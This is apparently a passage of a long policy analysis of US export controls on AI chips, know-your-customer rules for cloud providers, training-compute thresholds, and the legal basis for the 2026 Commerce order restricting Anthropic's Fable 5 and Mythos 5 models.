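Recent events suggest that China might retaliate. When BIS extended the Entity List's limits to majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China's commerce ministry responded with sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, which American tariffs had also helped to provoke. Both governments then suspended their measures. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and American defence manufacturers depend on them. The American suspension ends in January 2027, so a new law on remote access could come at a bad time. Supporters would rightly reply that having an export control to suspend gave Washington something to trade,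 and that this was partly how it obtained access to rare earths. But a control that a president may trade away does less to slow Chinese AI.

Host countries would lose data-centre customers, and American law would apply to more activity on their territory. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS could bring cases against foreign companies as well as American ones. A Malaysian cloud company could then face American penalties for providing a service in Malaysia that Malaysian law allowed. The Senate text names four countries, so most of the company's customers would be unaffected. Under the House text, the company would have to wait for BIS to specify which customers the rules covered.

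Of the three claims, the one about substitution has the most evidence behind it, and the claim that denial would work has the least. The November rule will provide some evidence on whether denial works, but it had been in force for less than three weeks when Congress published a proposal to go further.

### The defence bill for 2027

Neither version of the Remote Access Security Act had become law by 8 December 2026. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee in December 2025 and was still in committee, according to the legislative tracker PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. In February 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to prioritise the bill.

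Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Lawler proposed an amendment to add the House text to the bill, published as House Rules Committee's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In July, Senate leaders planned to include three other chip measures, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The news report reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) did not mention the Remote Access Security Act. Beijing objected to the Senate leaders' plan, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called it a new escalation.

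The AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department, before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, to certify to Congress that the sale would not help unauthorised parties use the chips remotely, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

The final negotiations added a stronger provision. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the three measures, along with language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the text would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to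 *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

As McGuire describes it, the defence bill goes further than either version of the Remote Access Security Act because it would require BIS to impose the control rather than leave the decision to the agency. BIS could still decide which licences to grant. If the provision covers only data centres overseas, as Faisal's account suggests, it would put much of the November rule into statute but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips in the United States. The House could vote on the bill within days of its release, but the Senate must also pass it and the president must sign it before the provision takes effect.

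## Identifying cloud customers and reporting large training runs

A licence requirement for remote access works only if cloud providers know who is renting their chips. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires them to find out. A government can impose either a KYC rule or a ban without the other. For example, a provider might have to identify a Chinese customer and report what it trains, yet still be free to serve it.

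Some versions of the duty require much more of a provider than others. Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 chips. Under the mildest rule, the provider checks that the company exists and that the person opening the account works there. A stricter rule requires the provider to find out who owns the company, and the owner might be in Shanghai. The provider may also have to record how many chips the company uses and for how long, tell the government if the company trains a very large model, or refuse to serve the company.

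American chip rules already push some companies to check who their customers are. The January 2026 rule on H200s (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users. The November rule gives data centres abroad a reason to count their Chinese-owned customers. Data centres already over its limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. But no American law requires cloud companies in general to identify their customers, though BIS proposed such a rule in January 2024.

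### The 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined requirements from two presidents' executive orders in one draft rule. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It told the Commerce Department to propose that American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify their foreign customers. The concern was that hackers could rent American servers and move to new ones before investigators caught up. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services and added a requirement to report large AI training runs.

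Each provider would need a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would have to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would also have to verify the identities of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25 per cent of it. Providers could choose any methods that gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would have to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

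A foreign reseller would need a similar programme. If evidence showed that it had none, the American provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. If a country or a particular foreign person were linked to a pattern of cyberattacks through American cloud services, the Commerce Secretary could also restrict or ban accounts from that country or for that person.

A provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's deal once it knew that the deal could result in training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge would have much the same broad meaning as in the export rules. The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner, estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and end dates and the type of chip, and describe how the customer protected its model weights. BIS left the reporting threshold to later rules. A run that began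 below it would become reportable if the provider later had reason to believe the run would exceed it.

The proposal would probably not have covered the best-known rentals. It applied to American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries, so a Japanese company renting chips to Tencent, or an Indonesian data centre serving INF Tech, would have had no duties unless it was reselling an American service. The government would have learned more about Chinese customers using data centres in Virginia, where public information is scarcest.

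BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 but has not issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the reseller checks. His own 2021 order was unaffected, so BIS could still finish the identity rules. In 2026, ChinaTalk called on BIS to do so, arguing that the government cannot know how China uses rented compute without information from cloud companies.

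### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. According to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), current law generally bars companies from giving the government customer content or records, so a provider that reports its suspicions takes a legal risk.

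In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said the bill "will require" companies to verify who their users are, but both sponsors' offices describe voluntary reporting.

Removing a legal obstacle is useful, but it gives providers little reason to look for misuse. A provider that reports a customer may lose that customer's business, while a competitor that never checks avoids this risk. A report could also be evidence that the provider knew about the misuse, and many export controls depend on what a company knew. Providers that already check their customers carefully are the most likely to report.

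### What a threshold of 10^26 operations would catch

Biden's order set an interim threshold for the training reports. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a tightly connected cluster, in a single data centre, capable of 10^20 operations a second.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that a run achieves 40 per cent of that rate:

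- Useful operations per chip-hour: 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18
- Chip-hours needed: 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) = about 69 million
- Time on 10,000 chips: about 6,900 hours, or 290 days

Renting an H100 typically costs $2 to $4 an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million to $280 million. Newer chips can do the same work for less. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal comes to $80,000 for each B200, or about $3 an hour if the contract lasts three years. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the run would cost around $85 million at that price, or about $50 million if the contract lasts five years.

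The table shows how long some of the clusters mentioned earlier would take to reach the threshold if they trained one model continuously, again at 40 per cent.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The most that Chinese-owned customers can use in one data centre under the November 2026 rule | 760 | Over 10 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,750 | About 500 days |
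| The example above | 10,000 | About 290 days |
| Tencent, Japan | 37,500 | About 77 days |

A reporting rule at this level would therefore affect very few customers. Arcee's cluster was slightly smaller than INF Tech's and would have needed about a year and a half to reach it. Biden's interim threshold was even narrower, since 10^20 operations a second requires about 100,000 H100s. The 10,000-chip run in the example would have fallen below that threshold, although it used enough operations in total. The November rule is based on capacity instead, so it covers many customers who could never train a model this large.

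As chips improve, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers more customers, because performing those operations costs less. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, a training run that costs $200 million today will cost about $100 million by early 2029. More companies will be able to afford it, including some whose models are unremarkable by then.

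Better training methods have the opposite effect, because developers need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, and its developer will not have to report it. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can reduce the requirement further.

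A fixed threshold can therefore catch more ordinary models and fewer dangerous ones over time. The 2024 proposal addressed this by letting the Commerce Department revise the technical conditions. Revisions would help only if officials knew which smaller models had become dangerous, and they would need to test models to find out.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Cloud providers can rule out most large training runs from billing records. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in faster 8-bit arithmetic, even if the chips never wait for data. The provider can therefore tell from the invoice alone that the total is below 10^26. For a larger rental, the provider cannot tell from the invoice whether the customer was training a model, because the chips could have been answering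 users' questions or sitting idle.

The number of chips and how the customer wants them connected are better evidence of whether the customer is training a large model. Training one usually takes a single block of thousands of chips, connected by very fast links, for weeks. A company serving a finished model to the public can run many separate copies, each on a few chips, and add or remove copies as demand changes.

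Network traffic can help to confirm whether a customer is training a model or running a service for users. During training, the chips repeatedly stop to exchange results, which produces regular bursts of traffic inside the data centre and comparatively little outside it. A service with many users receives a constant flow of small requests from outside, often with a daily peak. Power use can show similar patterns, and a provider can measure both without opening the customer's files.

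These signs are weaker evidence of purpose. Some scientific simulations also keep thousands of connected chips busy for weeks, and a model for drug discovery may look much like one for finding software flaws. A provider that rents out bare machines might have to ask the customer what the computation is for, but it could at least compare the answer with its own records.

Tan warns that customers can also spread their work across several clusters, perhaps through shell companies. Each provider would then see an ordinary customer of moderate size. A government that received records from all the providers could add up the totals, but only if the records showed that the customers were connected.

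The November rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites networked to share resources and work as one. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit at each of ten sites might therefore exceed it by connecting them to train a single model.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Researchers had proposed overseeing AI through cloud companies before BIS published its draft. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim suggested checks on the largest AI customers, with a threshold that the government would update. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and several co-authors proposed four possible roles for providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say about their work, and in some cases enforcing the rules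 by cutting customers off.

Checking developers' reports against cloud providers' rental records is probably the most useful addition to an identity check. If a developer told a regulator that it had trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the provider could check whether its records were consistent with that figure. The regulator would not need the training data or the weights. The method works less well if the provider wants to protect an important customer, or if the developer owns its data centre and there is no independent provider to ask.

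Work since 2025 has looked at cases where the parties do not trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large AI workloads. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Several of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have had little testing against a determined opponent.

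Some chips already offer part of what such a system needs. "Confidential computing" encrypts a customer's data even while the chip processes it, and the chip can produce a signed record of the software it loaded. A customer could use these features to prove that it ran an approved program without revealing its data. But the encryption also prevents the provider from inspecting the computation, so a rule would have to require the signed record too. It is harder to prove how much training a customer did, and that it did no more elsewhere.

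For now, a regulator would have to rely mainly on invoices, chip counts and traffic patterns. These are enough to find candidates for an audit, and Tan would use a compute threshold for the same purpose.

### What bank checks cost and catch

Bank rules are the obvious model for know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud services. American banks verify their customers, identify the people behind business accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The 2024 cloud proposal included some elements of the bank rules, such as the 25 per cent ownership test.

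Banks' anti-money-laundering checks are expensive. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, 19 American banks said they had spent about $2.4 billion on the checks in 2017, employed 14,000 people to do them and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of the reports. The banks have an interest in showing that the system wastes money, and their figures don't count criminals whom the checks deterred from trying to open an account. But other evidence also suggests that the checks catch little. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that governments seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money moving through the financial system.

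The United States is now trying to make banks' checks on customers less burdensome. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would change how often banks collect information about the owners of business accounts, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The FDIC (2026), which supervises many banks, welcomed the chance for banks to focus on the greatest threats.

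The government has also eliminated most of the requirements for American companies to report who owns them (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). The Treasury intends to make its narrower approach final, according to Debevoise's *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026). This would make cloud checks harder, because a provider dealing with an American shell company could not rely on an official record of its owners. The ownership test could also miss a large Chinese company whose many shareholders each own less than 25 per cent. A provider would therefore also have to ask where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is what the November rule depends on.

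Large training runs should be easier to find than laundered money. A bank has to find a few suspicious payments among millions, many of them small. Someone training a model with 10^26 operations has to spend tens of millions of dollars and usually negotiates a contract with the provider's staff. A provider might have only a few dozen customers of that size, so it could investigate each one properly.

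Looking for hackers is more like banking in that small customers need checking too, since one cheap server may be enough for an attack. The 2024 proposal tried to use the same identity checks to find both hackers and large training runs, so cloud providers would have had to check a huge number of customers who could never train a large model.

### Objections on privacy, cost and small providers

The privacy objection is strongest for ordinary accounts. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the proposal's effects on businesses and on users who value their privacy. A foreign journalist or dissident may have a good reason to rent a server anonymously, and every new store of identity records could be stolen. BIS said in its proposal that it believed many providers already collected the information it wanted. That is a fair point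 about payment details, but the proposal would also have standardised the records and made them easier for investigators to use.

A rule that applied only to large AI rentals would avoid most of this problem. A company spending $50 million on chips has much less reason to expect anonymity from its supplier, and the provider could make its report from billing data without reading the company's files.

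BIS estimated the cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, for 25 to 1,837 firms. The high figure assumes that every American telecommunications reseller also resells IaaS, which BIS itself thought unlikely. But BIS may have underestimated the cost of checking customers. It allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time per new account, or about $39, and assumed that each firm would open at most 1,000 relevant accounts a year. A provider opening 100,000 would spend $3.9 million on the initial checks alone, and difficult cases would take much longer than 20 minutes.

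Small firms would find this harder than Amazon or Microsoft would. About 99 per cent of the resellers in BIS's high estimate have no more than 500 employees. BIS rejected an exemption for small providers, arguing that attackers with unregulated access to even a small provider could threaten the wider network, but it proposed letting American resellers adopt a larger provider's identification programme. If a rule covered only AI, a small provider with too few chips for a large training run would have little to do, but the government would still need a way to detect customers who split a run among several such providers.

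ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported keeping malicious foreign users off American clouds but argued that the proposed customer checks would be ineffective. Hackers who already use stolen identities would have little trouble filling in a form. Hiding a large training run is harder because the customer must maintain a false identity through months of payments and technical support. A well-funded company might still manage it through a partner with a genuine business.

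American providers could also lose customers to foreign competitors. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported identity checks despite their limits but recommended that BIS delay the requirement to report training runs until allies had adopted matching rules. Otherwise, a foreign developer that wanted to avoid the reports could rent the same chips from a provider in Tokyo.

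The November rule partly addresses that concern, because it covers American chips in foreign data centres and gives their operators a reason to identify Chinese-owned customers. BIS could go further by making training reports a condition of new chip licences, as it did with reports on customers' use of compute under its 2024 data-centre programme. It could then get reports from many foreign providers without waiting for their governments to act, but those providers would be reporting to Washington on companies from their own countries.

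## Restricting access to a hosted model

If a provider cannot tell which of its users are foreign, the only sure way to obey an order to keep foreigners out is to block everyone. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within hours.

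Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, so users receive only the models' answers. The legality of the order depends largely on whether a person in Toronto who sends a question to an American server and reads the reply has received an export. Under the view of cloud services that BIS has held since 2009, that person probably has not. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

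### From release to recall

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine their most capable models before release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The government had seen a preview before the release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

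Researchers at Amazon then reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the models' release and sent the letter when that failed.

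Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it was an is-informed letter, a private notice that covered exports, reexports and transfers of either model, including deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, but the company's older models stayed available to everyone.

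The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had reviewed the risk of diversion and withdrawn the controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access to both returned on 1 July.

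By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and a share of its compute. The withdrawal letter let the department reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm says the specific terms are not public, so the commitments in the letter may differ from those Anthropic announced.

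The episode confirmed that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn almost immediately, but shutting out only some users was much harder. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it does, it could obey a similar order in future without cutting off Americans.

### What each side said about the danger

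The letter did not explain why the models were dangerous. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) quotes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". The official who spoke to Axios gave a more practical reason for the order, saying the government needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to strengthen its own systems.

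Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the seriousness of the finding. It said that the researchers had obtained only minor results, that other public models could produce them too, and that perfect safeguards were probably impossible for any developer. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a weakness of this kind would stop new releases across the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent process set out in statute.

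Anthropic later said it had tested eight other models, including a small one of its own and one from China, and that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is fairly good evidence that the reported weakness gave attackers little they didn't already have, although it comes from the company with the most to lose. The government has not published contrary evidence.

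But officials could reasonably have worried about more than a single report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If one group had got past Fable 5's safeguards in three days, another might reach more of the capabilities they blocked. A short pause makes some sense for that reason. It is less clear why the pause should have applied only to foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same weakness.

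Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Others thought the company had invited the order by describing its own products as dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes people on both sides. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which would make more sense if its concern was with the company. The motive does not settle whether the order was lawful, since the department could have had a bad reason for using a power it had.

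### The authority Commerce relied on

To defend the order in court, the Commerce Department would have had to show that:

1. the models are technology or software covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR);
2. the provisions it cited let it require a licence for them;
3. letting a foreigner use a model is an export or a "release" of it;
4. no exception puts the models outside the regulations.

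The letter named the models themselves rather than their weights, which are easier to treat as technology because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If the models were the controlled item, this was the first time the department had treated a whole AI model as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't say what that item was. The definition includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996 and wasn't written with language models in mind.

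One of the two provisions the department cited, 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the order covered every foreigner, including, for example, a nurse in Norway. The department could answer that a foreign agent might pose as a nurse, and that a company unable to check nationality is unlikely to spot a spy. That is a practical argument for a broad order, but the provision is about particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying it to all foreigners.

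The other provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better because it isn't limited to certain countries, but the same section calls for several agencies to identify these technologies together. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right that a letter needs no separate review, but the department would probably still have to show that the government had already identified models like Fable 5 as an emerging technology.

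BIS has sent many such letters to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the breadth of this one was new. Earlier letters typically concerned sales to particular customers, while this one covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it.

### Does using a model release it?

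The third premise is the weakest. The letter described two kinds of export: sending or taking the model out of the United States, and a deemed export, which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so a Canadian with a green card can receive controlled technology in Seattle, while a Canadian on a temporary work visa may need a licence.

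A release has to reveal something about the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one either. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so the essay considers it "a considerable stretch" to call an exchange of messages a release of the model.

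The table applies this to several people, assuming that the model's weights are controlled and that the content of its answers is not.

| What happens | On BIS's earlier approach | On the reasoning behind the June order |
|---|---|---|
| A user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question | No export of the model | Export |
| A Canadian on a work visa asks the same question in Seattle | No deemed export | Deemed export |
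| A Canadian engineer on a work visa handles the weights at Anthropic's offices | Probably a deemed export | Deemed export |
| A Canadian with a green card does the same work | No deemed export | No deemed export |
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Canada | Export | Export |

The engineer's case shows why a rule limited to weights would also have been awkward. Rozenshtein notes that such a rule would not have affected ordinary users but could have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from working on the safeguards the government wanted fixed.

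The deemed-export rule's treatment of object code is further evidence against the department. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but expressly excludes object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. A foreigner in the United States can therefore receive a working copy of a controlled program without its source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 gets less than this, because they never receive a copy of the model. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, so it does not help the user in Toronto.

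BIS's letters on cloud computing do help that user. In the closest one, from 2014, BIS found that a foreign customer who uses a finished program on the provider's server receives no export of software. BIS had not withdrawn any of the three letters when it wrote to Anthropic, and Mayer Brown says companies have relied on them widely. BIS wrote them for particular companies, and an agency may change its policy, but in the June letter BIS did not mention a change or give reasons for one.

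Five months earlier, the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, whose text may cover finished programs such as chatbots. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the letters, because the Senate hasn't passed it and Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

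The last premise is that no exception applies. Under 15 CFR 734.7, the regulations do not cover software and technology that are already available to the public, and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. However, the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain it. The claim that Anthropic had published the model therefore treats use as possession, as the department did when it called use an export. If a court accepted that assumption, Anthropic could reply that it had made Fable 5 available to the whole world three days before the order. It could not say this of Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

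### Distillation and dangerous answers

The department's best reply on the meaning of "release" is probably that access to the model gradually gives away the technology through distillation. A company that collects enough of Fable 5's answers can train another model to reproduce some of its abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do this.

Harvard Law Review again responds with a comparison to object code. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations do not treat handing over object code inside the United States as a deemed export. The possibility of copying a model through its answers should not be given more weight than the possibility of reverse engineering. Distillation also takes a huge number of requests, so it could justify limits on heavy users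 or on accounts that appear to work together, but it is a poor reason to cut off someone who asks ten questions a week.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. An answer might qualify, for example, if it contains information necessary to develop a cyberattack tool that is already on the control list. This argument avoids the dispute over release because the user plainly receives the answer. It would also apply if an engineer emailed the same information.

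This theory could support a narrower order, such as a ban on giving foreigners working attack code. But the June letter named two models, not a category of answers. Nearly all of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with cyberattacks, so the department would have had to argue that blocking all of them was the only reliable way to stop the few that did. That argument depends on how well the safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has asked for yet is at most potential access.

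Export licensing is also hard to apply to a hosted model in practice. An exporter normally knows what it is sending and to whom before it applies for a licence, but a model's provider does not know either until a user sends a question. The Cato Institute quotes two lawyers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who consider export rules "ill-suited" to systems that produce unlimited new answers for users who may be anonymous. A provider could refuse to discuss risky subjects with unverified users, but it could hardly apply for a licence for each reply.

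### Other powers the government might have used

BIS could have put the models on the Commerce Control List. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. A published entry could have stated which abilities make a model subject to control, and it would have applied to every developer. It would not by itself have made remote use an export. BIS has since removed the list's only classification for model weights, in a November 2026 rule.

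The Treasury's sanctions powers come from a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers a wider range of dealings with foreigners. Sanctions on Russia already prohibit supplying certain cloud-based services. But IEEPA doesn't allow the president to restrict "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review concludes that no single set of powers clearly supports what the government did.

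A court might still have upheld the order. Judges are often reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from much of the ordinary law on challenging agencies. A company that depends on the department for future licences also has good reason not to sue, and Anthropic chose to negotiate.

### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction to block its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). Legion, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech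 sues US* (2026). It also raised the argument about informational materials.

The department withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling on Legion's claims appears to have followed. The withdrawal gave the government a strong argument that the case was moot, because federal courts decide only live disputes and Legion had regained access to Fable 5. Legion could respond that a defendant should not avoid a ruling by stopping temporarily, especially when it has reserved the right to start again. The lawsuit has not produced a precedent that other companies could rely on if BIS sent the same letter to another developer.

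### The review framework in Order 14409

The executive order of 2 June deals with release, so it does not address what counts as an export. It gives officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to create a classified set of tests for a model's cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has passed a threshold on these tests and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered and can give the government access to it.

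The government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Public release comes after this partner stage, though summaries often describe the 30 days as the period before public release. The developer and the government together choose the partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no time limit on the partner stage, so the public could wait well over 30 days. A draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

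The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only that section, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The letter to Anthropic, which came ten days after the president signed the order, relied on export-control powers. It therefore did not contradict the order's wording, but it was much harder to reconcile with the order's emphasis on cooperation.

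Classifying the tests has a plausible security purpose, since a public list of dangerous tasks could help attackers and would let developers train their models to do badly on those tasks. But the law firm Ropes & Gray says that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and that outsiders cannot comment on the criteria. The firm adds that a foreign developer might hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

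The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and the order provides no new money. The tests also concern only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would apparently not be covered.

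### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished rules

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a government review before the framework was due. On 26 June, the day the department partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had shown the government what the model could do, and it also told officials who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks. Axios reports that the company considered such reviews unsustainable.

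No public document shows that OpenAI was legally required to do this. Two weeks earlier, however, it had seen the government force a competitor's models offline. A developer in that position might agree to almost any reasonable request, and an observer could not tell whether it had agreed out of concern about cyberattacks or fear of a letter from the government. Both probably played a part.

The framework was still not public in mid-October, more than two months after the deadline. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about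 the framework.

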